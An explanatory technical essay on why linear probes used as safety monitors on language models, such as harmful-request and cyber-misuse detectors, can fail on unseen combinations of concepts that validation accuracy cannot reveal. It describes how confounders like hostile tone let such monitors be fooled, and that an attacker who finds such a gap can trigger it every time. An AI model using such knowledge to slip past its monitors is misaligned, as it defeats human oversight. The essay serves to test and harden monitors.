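# Compositional distribution shift and why validation accuracy cannot warn that a probe will fail

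## Probes, features and new combinations of familiar concepts

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal state as input and predicts some property of whatever the network is processing. A probe on a language model might predict whether a text is French, whether a statement in it is false, or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Properties like these are concepts, which an input may have or lack, sometimes to a degree.

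A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents its internal state for each token as a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, called the activation. The individual numbers need not mean anything on their own, so reading a concept out of an activation takes a classifier and some labelled examples.

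### Training a linear probe

Most probes are linear, or start from a linear one. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant called the bias. Given an activation y, it multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias:

s = w·y + b

The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then turns the score s into a probability that the concept is present. To fit w and b, the builder collects inputs with known labels (t = 1 if the concept is present, t = 0 if not), runs them through the network and stores the activations. Where a text has many tokens, the simplest course is to average over them. Training then looks for the weights and bias that make the average logistic loss small:

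loss = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p)

The loss is larger for confident mistakes. If the concept is absent and the probe gives it a probability of 0.6, the loss is about 0.9; at 0.99 it is 4.6. The network stays frozen while the probe is trained. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio noted in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. If a linear probe fails later, the optimisation is seldom the reason.

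To turn a probe's probability into a decision, the builder has to choose a threshold. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that look for cyberattack requests in prompts sent to Google's Gemini models. They chose each threshold on a validation set by minimising a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with the largest weight on false alarms from ordinary traffic. To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that the probe ranks negative examples above positive ones more often than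 not.

The validation set normally comes from a random split. The builder shuffles the labelled examples, sets aside perhaps a fifth, trains the probe on the rest and reports its accuracy on the part set aside. The standard framework described in Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) uses one annotated dataset for both training and evaluation. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise a few hundred examples, and testing it on held-out data exposes this. Builders also use held-out data to make design choices. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the layer to read by cross-validated AUROC, which means repeating the split several times and averaging the results. But a random split gives the validation set the same mixture of inputs as the training set, including the same combinations of concepts, so the score cannot reveal a failure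 on combinations that neither set contains.

### From measuring instrument to monitor

That limitation mattered less when probes were research tools. Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word vectors to learn which grammatical and semantic properties the vectors contained. Alain and Bengio introduced the name "probe" a year later and compared probes to thermometers that could be placed at many points in a network to take measurements without disturbing it. They put linear probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and trained each one to predict what the picture showed. The error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they probed, because the classes became easier to separate deeper in the network.

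Used this way, a probe tests whether a given layer of the network contains information about a property. Belinkov warns that a successful probe does not establish that the network uses the information. But a researcher who asks only whether the information is present can choose the dataset and draw conclusions about it.

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether statements were true, and some products now use probes to monitor models. Running a second language model over every conversation can double the computing bill, whereas a probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a small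 recurrent probe that scores every token for signs of cyber misuse as the model processes and generates text. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) calls safety monitoring a common production use of probes. Once a probe is deployed, users choose the inputs, and some of those users are hostile. Their inputs may combine topic, language and intent in ways that are missing from the data the builder collected.

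### Activations as sums of directions

To say exactly what a "mixture" is, it helps to have a model of how concepts end up in an activation. The usual one is linear:

y = Az

The vector z has one entry per concept, which gives the concept's strength in the input and is zero if the concept is absent. Each column of the matrix A is one concept's direction in activation space. The product Az is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its concept's strength.

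Take an invented network whose activations have only two numbers, and three concepts: "false", "French" and "medical", with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). If every concept that is present has strength 1, the activations are these:

| Input | z (false, French, medical) | y |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement in French, not medical | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| A true medical statement in French | (0, 1, 1) | (0.8, 1.6) |
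| A false medical statement, not in French | (1, 0, 1) | (1.8, 0.6) |

Linear representation is the property that a network's activations have this form, at least approximately and up to a constant offset. It does not guarantee linear access, the further property that a linear probe can read each concept back out. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the two properties in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*.

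The invented network already holds more concepts than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. Researchers suspect that superposition is normal in language models, because the concepts needed to write about the world far outnumber the few thousand dimensions available. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so some of them overlap. As a result, a probe with weights (1, 0), which looks like the obvious detector for "false", gives a score of 0.8 to the true medical statement. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), calls this interference, meaning that a readout along one direction also picks up every overlapping direction that is active on the same input. Superposition remains workable because of sparsity, which means that any one text involves only a few of the possible concepts.

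In a real network, nobody knows A. One can try to estimate it from unlabelled activations by looking for a list of directions such that each activation can be rebuilt as a sum of a few of them. The list is called a dictionary, and each entry is called a feature. Many authors also use "feature" for what z records, but the distinction matters because a learned feature may not match a concept that a person would recognise.

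A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that learns a dictionary of features together with an encoder. The encoder computes in a single pass which features are active in an activation and how strongly. The dictionary then turns those strengths back into an activation, and training adjusts both parts to make this reconstruction close to the original. Sparse coding uses a dictionary without an encoder, solving a separate optimisation problem for each activation to find the few features that best reconstruct it.

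### Compositional shift

An input's combination, written S, is the set of concepts present in it. In the table, the first input has S = {false, French}. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) model an activation as the result of a sequence of random draws. They first draw S from a probability distribution p(S) over combinations, then draw the strengths of the concepts in S and set every other entry of z to zero. The activation is then y = Az.

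A compositional shift changes only the first step. S comes from one distribution in training and another in use, while the strengths follow the same rule given S and each concept keeps its direction. In the most extreme case, some combinations have zero probability in training and positive probability in use, although every concept in them appears in training. The smallest example that Barin-Pacela and colleagues give has three concepts. Training pairs the first concept with the second and the second with the third, and the test pairs the first with the third. With the invented concepts, the probe for "false" would be trained on the first two rows of the table and then be applied to the third. Its training data would include false statements and medical statements, but no statements that were both.

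Gaps of this kind are hard to avoid. A thousand concepts yield about 166 million different sets of three, so no labelled dataset will contain an example of each. The image classification benchmark Waterbirds has a milder version of the problem, because some combinations are rare in its training data but not missing. Most of its training pictures show waterbirds in front of water and landbirds in front of land, and the difficult test pictures swap the backgrounds.

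Other kinds of shift can also break a probe, and they need other remedies. For example, class frequency shifts if half of the training prompts are attacks but only one in ten thousand live prompts is. If the live attacks still look like the training attacks, and the harmless live prompts still look like the harmless training prompts, no new combination has appeared. The threshold will need to change, but the AUROC stays the same.

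A change of style or format keeps the same combination of concepts but changes how the activations represent it. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones, where a similar request may be surrounded by thousands of unrelated tokens. If a probe for false statements is trained on English and French and then applied to Japanese, the input contains an entirely new concept, whose direction was in none of the training examples.

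These boundaries depend on which concepts one chooses to list. If the list includes "written in slang", and the training data contain slang and false statements but no false statements in slang, then a change of style is also a compositional shift.

### An older argument about recombination

The concern that a neural network may learn individual concepts and still fail on new combinations of them is much older than language models. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* criticized the neural networks of their day as theories of the mind. Their main argument relied on a property they called systematicity. For example, any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might well be able to say only one of these, because each phrase can be learned without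 the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that speakers don't have such gaps because they build sentences out of parts, and each part contributes roughly the same meaning to every sentence it appears in. They allowed for exceptions such as "kicked the bucket".

The equation y = Az requires the same of activations. The column of A for "French" must stay the same whatever else the text is about. A concept whose direction changed depending on the other concepts present would be like a word that loses its usual meaning in an idiom.

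For thirty years the dispute relied largely on thought experiments. Lake and Baroni (2017) tested it experimentally in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump twice", each paired with a sequence of actions, and trained recurrent networks to translate the commands into actions. When the commands were split at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. When the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training, the best network got 20.8% right. In a third split, the networks saw "jump" only by itself during training, along with other verbs in every construction, and were then tested on commands like "jump twice". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that they did very poorly on this split too. All three splits used the same grammar and differed only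 in how the commands were divided between training and testing.

Networks have improved a great deal since then. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard transformer, the architecture used in today's language models, on a long series of small artificial languages, each requiring it to recombine words it had just been shown. Its error rates on tests of the "jump" kind fell below 1%, and they declared the 1988 challenge met.

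Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, disagree. They found that the trained network struggled with rules only slightly different from those in its training. They add that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of systematicity, and that good performance does not provide one. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) is more favourable to the networks, partly because people are not perfectly systematic either. The evidence seems to support the limited claim that practice at recombining makes networks much better at it, at least for combinations that resemble the ones they practised.

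Someone building a probe does not need to settle much of this, because the network and the probe learn separately. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic internal representations. A system can have systematic representations without behaving systematically if an unsystematic component sits between the representations and the output. A probe can be such a component. The language model may have been trained on an immense range of text and may handle a false medical claim without difficulty, but the probe has been trained only on its builder's labelled examples and can miss the falsehood even when the activation encodes it.

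## Why held-out accuracy says nothing about absent combinations

### Splitting the error by combination

A probe's error rate on its training distribution is a weighted average over combinations:

R = Σ p(S) R(S)

The weight p(S) is the probability of combination S in the training distribution, and R(S) is the probe's error rate on inputs with that combination. A compositional shift changes these weights and leaves each R(S) as it was. If q(S) is the probability of S in use, the error rate in use is

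R_use = Σ q(S) R(S)

A validation set from a random split estimates R, the sum of p(S)R(S) over all combinations S. When a combination is absent from the training distribution, p(S) is zero, so R(S) doesn't affect the sum. Two probes that agree on every familiar combination therefore get the same validation score, even if one is always right on the absent combinations and the other is always wrong.

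Suppose a probe makes no mistakes on familiar combinations, and 10% of the inputs in use have combinations that never occurred in training. A perfect validation score is then compatible with any error rate in use from 0 to 10%. More validation data does not narrow that range, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the error rate on familiar combinations. If that rate were 1%, for example, going from 1,000 validation examples to 100,000 would cut the standard error of the estimate from about 0.3 percentage points to 0.03. Cross-validation doesn't help either, since all of its splits come from the same pool.

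A low validation score is still a good reason to reject a probe, because errors on familiar combinations recur whenever those combinations appear in use.

### A perfect score and two wrong answers

Suppose a network has two concepts, z1 and z2, each either 0 or 1, and its activation is y = (z1, 2·z2). Each concept has its own dimension, so there is no superposition, but z2 moves the activation twice as far as z1. The builder wants a probe for z1, but in the training data the two concepts are either both present or both absent. This makes z2 a confounder, a concept that occurs together with the target concept in training and that a probe may read instead.

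The maximum-margin probe is the linear probe whose decision boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The training activations are (0, 0) and (1, 2), so the boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the segment between them. This gives the weights (1, 2), the score z1 + 4·z2 and a threshold of 2.5. The table compares this probe with one that uses only z1, with a threshold of 0.5.

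| (z1, z2) | Activation | In training? | z1 present? | Maximum-margin score | Score of the z1-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | yes | no | 0, right | 0, right |
| (1, 1) | (1, 2) | yes | yes | 5, right | 1, right |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | no | yes | 1, wrong | 1, right |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | no | no | 4, wrong | 0, right |

Both probes score 100% on any validation set from the training distribution, but on the new combinations the maximum-margin probe scores 0% and the other scores 100%. Ordinary training produces the maximum-margin probe, even though the other probe is also linear and has the same validation accuracy.

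Under the logistic loss, each example changes the weights by the step size times (t − p)·y, which is a multiple of its activation y. The example at (0, 0) therefore contributes nothing, and the example at (1, 2) always moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). If gradient descent starts from zero weights, the weights stay along that direction. A penalty on the squared weights makes them smaller but doesn't change their ratio.

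To give the two training activations scores of −1 and +1, the maximum-margin probe needs the weights (0.4, 0.8), a vector of length 0.89, while the z1-only probe needs (2, 0), of length 2. The margin is one divided by this length, so preferring small weights is the same as preferring large margins. This preference is usually sensible, because a large margin protects against noise, but here it favours z2, which moves the activation further, so a smaller weight on it produces the same change in score. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights, a common way to get a probe with few non-zero weights, would be even worse because it would put all the weight on z2.

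The outcome depends on the factor of 2. If we replace it with a, the activation is (z1, a·z2), the score is z1 + a²·z2, and the threshold is (1 + a²)/2. The probe is then wrong on both new combinations when a is above 1 and right on both when a is below 1. When a equals 1, both scores equal the threshold. Validation accuracy is 100% in all three cases, and in a real network the builder doesn't know a.

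### The kernel theory of new combinations

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) give a more general account in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* They study kernel models, which pass an input through a fixed transformation and train only a linear readout on the result. A linear probe on a frozen network is one such model. Gradient descent from zero weights finds the smallest weights that fit the training data, as in the example. The paper's main assumption is that the similarity of two inputs, measured by the dot product of their representations, depends only on how many components (values of individual concepts) they share.

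From this they prove that the model's output is always a sum of values, one for each component and one for each conjunction of components that occurred together in training. With two components, the output for a training combination is

f1(z1) + f2(z2) + f12(z1, z2)

For a new combination the last term is missing, because nothing in training has set it, and the output is f1(z1) + f2(z2). The training data may fix the total without fixing how it divides among the terms. In the two-concept example, f1 contributes 1 and f2 contributes 4. Any other division of the total of 5 would have served equally well on the training data, and the preference for small weights picked this one. (The example departs from the theory's assumption because z2 moves the activation further than z1. Under the assumption, the total would divide evenly and the probe would be undecided on both new combinations.)

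Even when some choice of values would give the right answer everywhere, training may not find it. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe two reasons. One is a "memorization leak". If the representation encodes conjunctions as well as single components, the readout stores part of each answer in f12, and that part is lost on a new combination. The other is a shortcut bias, in which the readout relies on a component that predicts most of the training labels. Both are at work in a small case that they solve exactly: two components with two values each, a label that depends only on the first component, and three of the four combinations in training. The margin on the fourth is

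m = 2s² / (1 − 2s²)

Here s measures how strongly the representation encodes each single component. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the representation encodes no conjunctions. At s = 0.5 the margin on the fourth combination is 1, the same as in training. At 0.4 it is 0.47, and at 0.3 it is 0.22. The model still gets the fourth combination right, but as s falls, a smaller disturbance is enough to make it wrong.

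A harder task has a context and two features. The label is the category of feature 1 in context 1 and the category of feature 2 in context 2. The hardest training set leaves out every input in which feature 1 indicates category 2 and feature 2 indicates category 1. In the remaining data, guessing category 1 in context 1 and category 2 in context 2 is right two times out of three, but on the withheld inputs it is always wrong. The kernel models got either all or none of the withheld inputs right, depending on the representation. Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers on image versions of the task, and all three did worse than chance on this split. They did better than chance on splits that withheld fewer combinations.

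The theory also distinguishes the variety of the training data from its volume. In one task, the model has to add two hidden numbers, and the training set contains every pair in which at least one number is among p reference values. On new pairs, the model's answer is a constant fraction of the correct sum. At s = 0.4, this fraction is 0.67 with one reference value and 0.89 with four. It does not depend on how many copies of each pair the training set contains.

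It is uncertain how far this carries over to language-model probes. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test language models, and they offer no quantitative bounds for deep networks. In 1,800 image models whose representations only partly met their assumption, the outputs were still close to sums of the predicted kind, but error did not fall with s as the theory predicts it should. The theory explains why a probe can fit its training data and fail on new combinations, but it does not give an error rate for a particular probe.

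### Rare combinations

Real data often contain a combination a few times instead of never, but a random split is only slightly better at detecting failures on these rare combinations. A combination with probability 0.001 is missing from a validation set of 1,000 examples with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. If it does appear, it will probably appear once or twice, too few times to estimate R(S). A probe that gets this combination wrong every time loses 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on average, well within the sampling error of a validation set that size. If the combination later makes up a fifth of the traffic, the same failure lowers accuracy by 20 points, and an attacker who discovers the failure can trigger it every time.

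Rare combinations can add up to a substantial part of the data. For example, a thousand combinations that each have probability 0.0001 make up a tenth of all inputs, yet about 900 of them will be missing from a validation set of 1,000 examples.

Unlike absent combinations, rare ones become measurable with more data. About 3,000 validation examples give a 95% chance of including a combination with probability 0.001 at least once, and 30,000 would include it about 30 times. Rare examples can also help in training. In the two-concept example, adding a single example of (1, 0) to the training set turns the exact maximum-margin probe into the z1-only probe, which also gets (0, 1) right. But most builders penalise large weights or stop training early, and the training loss, like the validation score, weights each combination by p(S), so one example among thousands may hardly change the probe.

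### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A cleverer training method might seem to offer a way out, especially if it could also use unlabelled inputs from deployment. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied this situation. Their learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled examples from a new one, and its error on the new distribution is what counts. They considered three assumptions:

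- Covariate shift: a given input has the same label, or the same probability of each label, under both distributions.
- Low joint error: some classifier of the chosen type has a low error on both distributions.
- Small distance: any region on which two classifiers of that type disagree has nearly the same probability under both distributions.

Earlier work had shown that low joint error and small distance are together enough. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either of them. With covariate shift and low joint error alone, they construct distributions on which any algorithm, however large its two samples, has an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2 for some labelling that satisfies both assumptions. The same is true of covariate shift and small distance alone. The theorems put mild conditions on the type of classifier, and linear probes meet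 them.

The two-concept example shows how the proof works. Suppose one builder wants a probe for z1 and another wants a probe for z2. Their training sets are identical, labels included, and so are their unlabelled samples from deployment, so any learner has the same information in both cases. But the builders need opposite answers on (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any probe's error rates for the two builders therefore add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time for at least one of them. Covariate shift holds for both builders, and each could have a linear probe with no errors, but the small-distance assumption fails. The maximum-margin probe and the z1-only probe agree on all the training inputs and disagree on all the new ones, so the distance is as large as it can be.

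The builder knows which concept the probe should detect, but the learner has only the labels, and these fit both concepts until someone labels an input that has one without the other.

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee, but they don't imply that probes usually fail. Stronger assumptions can restore the guarantee, though it may still require many examples. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, although most of them can be unlabelled.

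*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that estimating an existing probe's accuracy on a new distribution is, in general, no easier than training a good probe for it. Suppose we know the training distribution and its labels perfectly, and know everything about the new distribution except its labels. If nothing restricts the classifier, we can determine its accuracy on the new distribution only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, also determines how the labels depend on the new inputs. Therefore, no single estimation method can work for every kind of shift.

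The covariate shift assumption determines the labels if every input that can occur in use could also have occurred in training. One can then estimate the error in use by weighting each validation example by its probability in use divided by its probability in training. An absent combination has zero probability in training, so this ratio is undefined.

Estimators that use unlabelled data can still be useful. Garg and colleagues propose one that sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation examples below it equals the validation error rate. It then estimates the error on new inputs as the share that fall below the same threshold. On image and language benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method relies on the classifier being less confident where it is wrong. This holds in the two-concept example, where the wrong scores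 lie 1.5 from the decision threshold and the right ones 2.5. If z2 moved the activation ten times as far as z1, the distances would be 49.5 and 50.5. In either case, the estimate would be the same for a builder who wants z1 as for one who wants z2, although the true accuracy on the new combinations is 0% for one and 100% for the other.

Another family of methods estimates accuracy from how much several trained models agree on new inputs. The usual justification requires the models' confidence to match their accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, found that agreement ranked models well even where this condition failed, with rank correlations of 0.926 on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects and 0.979 on microscope images of cells. But for linear probes, agreement may be weak evidence of accuracy. The training problem is convex, so repeated runs on the same data tend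 to produce the same probe, and copies of the maximum-margin probe would agree perfectly even when they were all wrong.

### Many predictors with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors with about the same held-out performance. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, where the predictor that the builder wants would score worse on held-out data. A skin-cancer classifier that uses the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions is a case of conflict, because the marks improve its held-out score. The two-concept example is a case of underspecification, since the z1-only probe loses no held-out accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues connect underspecification with what statisticians call a lack of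 positivity, which here means that some combinations have zero probability.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" measures underspecification by training the same model repeatedly with small, arbitrary changes. Fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, which differed only in their random seed, averaged 75.9% on the ImageNet validation set, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's validation accuracy did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated images. In another experiment, 100 language models were all between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate at working out whom a pronoun refers to, but the correlation between each model's gender associations for professions and US employment statistics ranged from 0.26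 to 0.51.

D'Amour and colleagues' genetics experiment is closer to probing, because it uses linear models and inputs that nearly duplicate each other. Neighbouring genetic variants tend to occur together, so a model that predicts eye pressure can use any one variant from a cluster. They built 1,000 such models by choosing different representatives from each cluster. All of them did about equally well on people from the mainly British training population. Their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

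A linear probe is less sensitive to the random seed than a deep network, but its builder makes other choices that can leave the validation score unchanged. One is whether to standardise the activations, a routine step that rescales each entry to have the same spread. In the two-concept example, standardising removes the factor of 2, and the probe goes from wrong on both new combinations to undecided on both, while its validation accuracy stays at 100%.

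### When accuracy before and after a shift rises together

The strongest evidence against this argument comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested them before and after a range of shifts. On many of these shifts, the accuracies fell almost exactly on a straight line after rescaling to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%. The line explained 99.7% of the variance for 1,060 models trained on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing the architecture, the amount of data or the length of training moved models along the line but seldom off it. Although worst-case theorems allow otherwise, the model with the better validation score is nearly always the better model after such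 shifts.

Some shifts did not follow the linear relationship between accuracy before and after the shift. On tissue slides from a hospital that was absent from training, models with 95% accuracy before the shift had anywhere from about 50% to 95% after it. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relationship, with the line explaining only 44% of the variance.

Miller and colleagues' theorem for linear classifiers helps to classify compositional shift. They model each class as a round cloud of points in d dimensions, and the shift as stretching or shrinking the data and moving it in a random direction. If the classifier's weights are independent of that direction, the rescaled accuracies on the original and shifted data lie close to a line, and their deviation from it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The deviation is small because a random direction in a high-dimensional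 space is nearly perpendicular to any given set of weights. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/64.

Compositional shift violates the independence condition. Removing a confounder from inputs that always had it moves their activations along the confounder's direction, which the probe has learned to weight. In the two-concept example, the cosine between z2's direction and the maximum-margin weights is 0.89. Miller and colleagues note that the relationship can break down when an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift. In a compositional shift, the correlation in the training data has the same effect without an adversary.

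Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that on some real datasets, models with better held-out scores do worse after the shift, so choosing by held-out score misses the best models. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked for the conditions that cause this. They fine-tuned more than 400 image models on satellite pictures whose labels were correlated with the region of the world. With clean labels, accuracy before and after the shift rose together despite this correlation. When they corrupted half the labels and trained the models until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, the relationship became negative. When the models did not fit the corrupted labels completely, the relationship weakened but stayed positive.

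Their theorem for linear classifiers has three conditions. The classifier must give at least a minimum weight to each irrelevant feature it uses, the shift must on average push those features against the weights, and the original margins must be small compared with the total push. Under these conditions, as the number of irrelevant features in use grows, the probability that the shift changes a positive label to a negative one approaches 1. This is consistent with the theorem of Miller and colleagues, which assumes a shift direction unrelated to the weights. In simulations with noisy labels, more training data raised accuracy before the shift and lowered it afterwards, because the classifier used more of the irrelevant features.

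Wrong labels combined with complete fitting are a realistic worry for probes, because builders often get their labels from another model, and a probe that memorises its training examples memorises the wrong labels too. Regularisation and early stopping are easy to apply and kept the relationship positive in the satellite experiment, but they don't help against a confounder that predicts every label correctly, as z2 does.

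In *The Geometry of Logic* (2026), the small network with the lowest average error on familiar data (1.8) had the highest after the shift (11,916). The paper attributes such failures to networks using the size of a number instead of the true-or-false flag that should have decided the answer. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a gap of 8.4 percentage points for classifiers of malicious prompts on Llama-3.1-8B when the test data came from a dataset left out of training. None of the seven standard remedies tested in the paper closed the gap.

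Validation accuracy can therefore be evidence of robustness when a builder is comparing models under a kind of shift for which someone has already measured the relationship. Even then, the builder needs labelled examples from after the shift to find the line, and can't tell how large the drop will be without it. The line also doesn't help the builder choose among probes with identical scores, such as several that all reach 100%. For a combination that is absent from training, R(S) can take any value from 0 to 1 whatever the validation score. To certify the probe there, the builder needs either labelled examples of the combination or an assumption about how the probe treats it, and validation accuracy cannot test that assumption.

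## How to build a test from withheld combinations

A withheld-combination test is a set of labelled examples that combine concepts in ways missing from the probe's training data. The builder lists the concepts that might matter, counts the training examples for each combination, and obtains test examples for the combinations left out of training.

### Listing the concepts and counting the combinations

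Suppose a company wants a probe that detects harmful requests to a chatbot. Its training data has 1,000 harmful requests from a forum where people write aggressively and 1,000 harmless ones from a help desk with polite customers. A tenth of each group is in French. The target concept is "request is harmful", and the obvious confounder is "tone is hostile". The company also lists "text is French", because some of its users will write in French.

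Confounders often enter through a difference in how the builder obtained the positive and negative examples. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built a dataset in which the false answers came from models playing characters such as a flat-earther, while the true answers came from the same models acting as a helpful assistant. The system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, was therefore enough to predict every label. They also tested for three confounders that are harder to spot: whether the model finds the answer likely, whether the answer agrees with the character's beliefs, and whether it follows the user's instructions.

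If the target and a suspected confounder sometimes disagree in the existing data, a partial correlation can help to separate them. Write P for the probe's output, Y for the target, Z for the confounder and r for the correlation between two of them. The partial correlation measures how closely P follows Y after allowing for Z:

r(P, Y | Z) = [r(P, Y) − r(P, Z) r(Y, Z)] / √[(1 − r(P, Z)²)(1 − r(Y, Z)²)]

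*Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to probes for numbers such as a person's year of birth. But harm and tone always match in the company's 2,000 examples, so r(Y, Z) is 1 and the formula gives zero divided by zero. No reanalysis of these examples can separate harm from tone.

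The next step is to label every example for every listed concept, not just the target. Labelling errors matter most for rare combinations. If the company's labeller gets the tone wrong 1% of the time, about ten of the harmful requests will be mislabelled as polite, and an empty combination will seem to contain examples. Someone should read the examples in any nearly empty combination.

The counts then go into a table with one row, or cell, for each combination. The last column gives the outputs of a probe that reads only tone.

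| Request | Tone | Language | Training examples | Source of test examples | Tone-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | hostile | English | 900 | random split | right |
| harmless | polite | English | 900 | random split | right |
| harmful | hostile | French | 100 | random split, or withhold all 100 | right |
| harmless | polite | French | 100 | random split | right |
| harmful | polite | English | 0 | write them | wrong |
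| harmful | polite | French | 0 | write them | wrong |
| harmless | hostile | English | 0 | write them | wrong |
| harmless | hostile | French | 0 | write them | wrong |

With many concepts, the full table becomes unwieldy, so it is easier to count pairs of values. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) measures the share of value pairs in the test data that never occur in the training data. The company's three concepts have 12 value pairs. Its training data lack two of them, "harmful and polite" and "harmless and hostile", so a test with all eight cells scores 2/12, or 0.17. Cody and colleagues trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. On digits rotated 45 degrees, it was right on 49% of the images whose value pairs all occurred in training and 18% of those with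 a new pair.

### Withholding a cell or writing one

The easiest way to test a probe on a new combination is to withhold one that the builder already has examples of. The company can remove the 100 harmful French requests, train a probe on the other 1,900 examples and test it on the 100. These requests are real and already labeled.

This test has two limitations. It examines a probe trained on 1,900 examples, not the one the company will deploy. Half of the French texts in the full dataset are harmful, but none are after the removal, so a probe trained on the reduced data may learn to treat French as a sign of harmlessness when one trained on the full data would not. The test also can't show whether a probe relies on tone, because all 100 requests are hostile and a probe that uses only tone would get every one right.

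To test for tone, the company has to write harmful requests that are polite and harmless requests that are hostile, in both languages. It can run this test on the deployed probe without retraining it, because no training data have to be removed. A probe that detects only harm gets all these examples right, for an AUROC of 1, while a probe that detects only tone gets them all wrong, for an AUROC of 0.

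A result from Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, helps with interpreting a failure. They ask which missing cells a learner could work out from the cells it has. Treat each cell as a list of its values and allow sums and differences of cells whose weights add up to 1. The withheld French cell is then within reach:

(harmful, hostile, French) = (harmful, hostile, English) − (harmless, polite, English) + (harmless, polite, French)

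A polite harmful cell is not reachable, because harm and hostility have equal weight in every training cell and therefore in every such sum. Mahajan and colleagues prove that if each concept contributes a separate term to the log-probability of an input, a suitable method can classify all the reachable cells correctly, and that this guarantee cannot extend to the others. Failure on the French cell therefore justifies looking for a better training method, and failure on the polite harmful cells justifies collecting different training data.

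### Matched pairs

Written examples are most informative in matched pairs that differ in a single concept. "Could you please tell me how to read my partner's messages without her noticing?" is harmful. "Could you please tell me how to read my own messages without a connection?" is harmless but has nearly the same tone, language, topic and length, so tone cannot explain a difference between the probe's scores for the two.

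*Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) extends pairs to groups of four, which contain every combination of two concepts in the same context. It also uses different names in the training, development and test sentences, so a classifier cannot succeed by memorising names. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (Cao and Wang, 2026) provides 96 sets of seven sentences, most of which change one thing at a time, such as who acts on whom.

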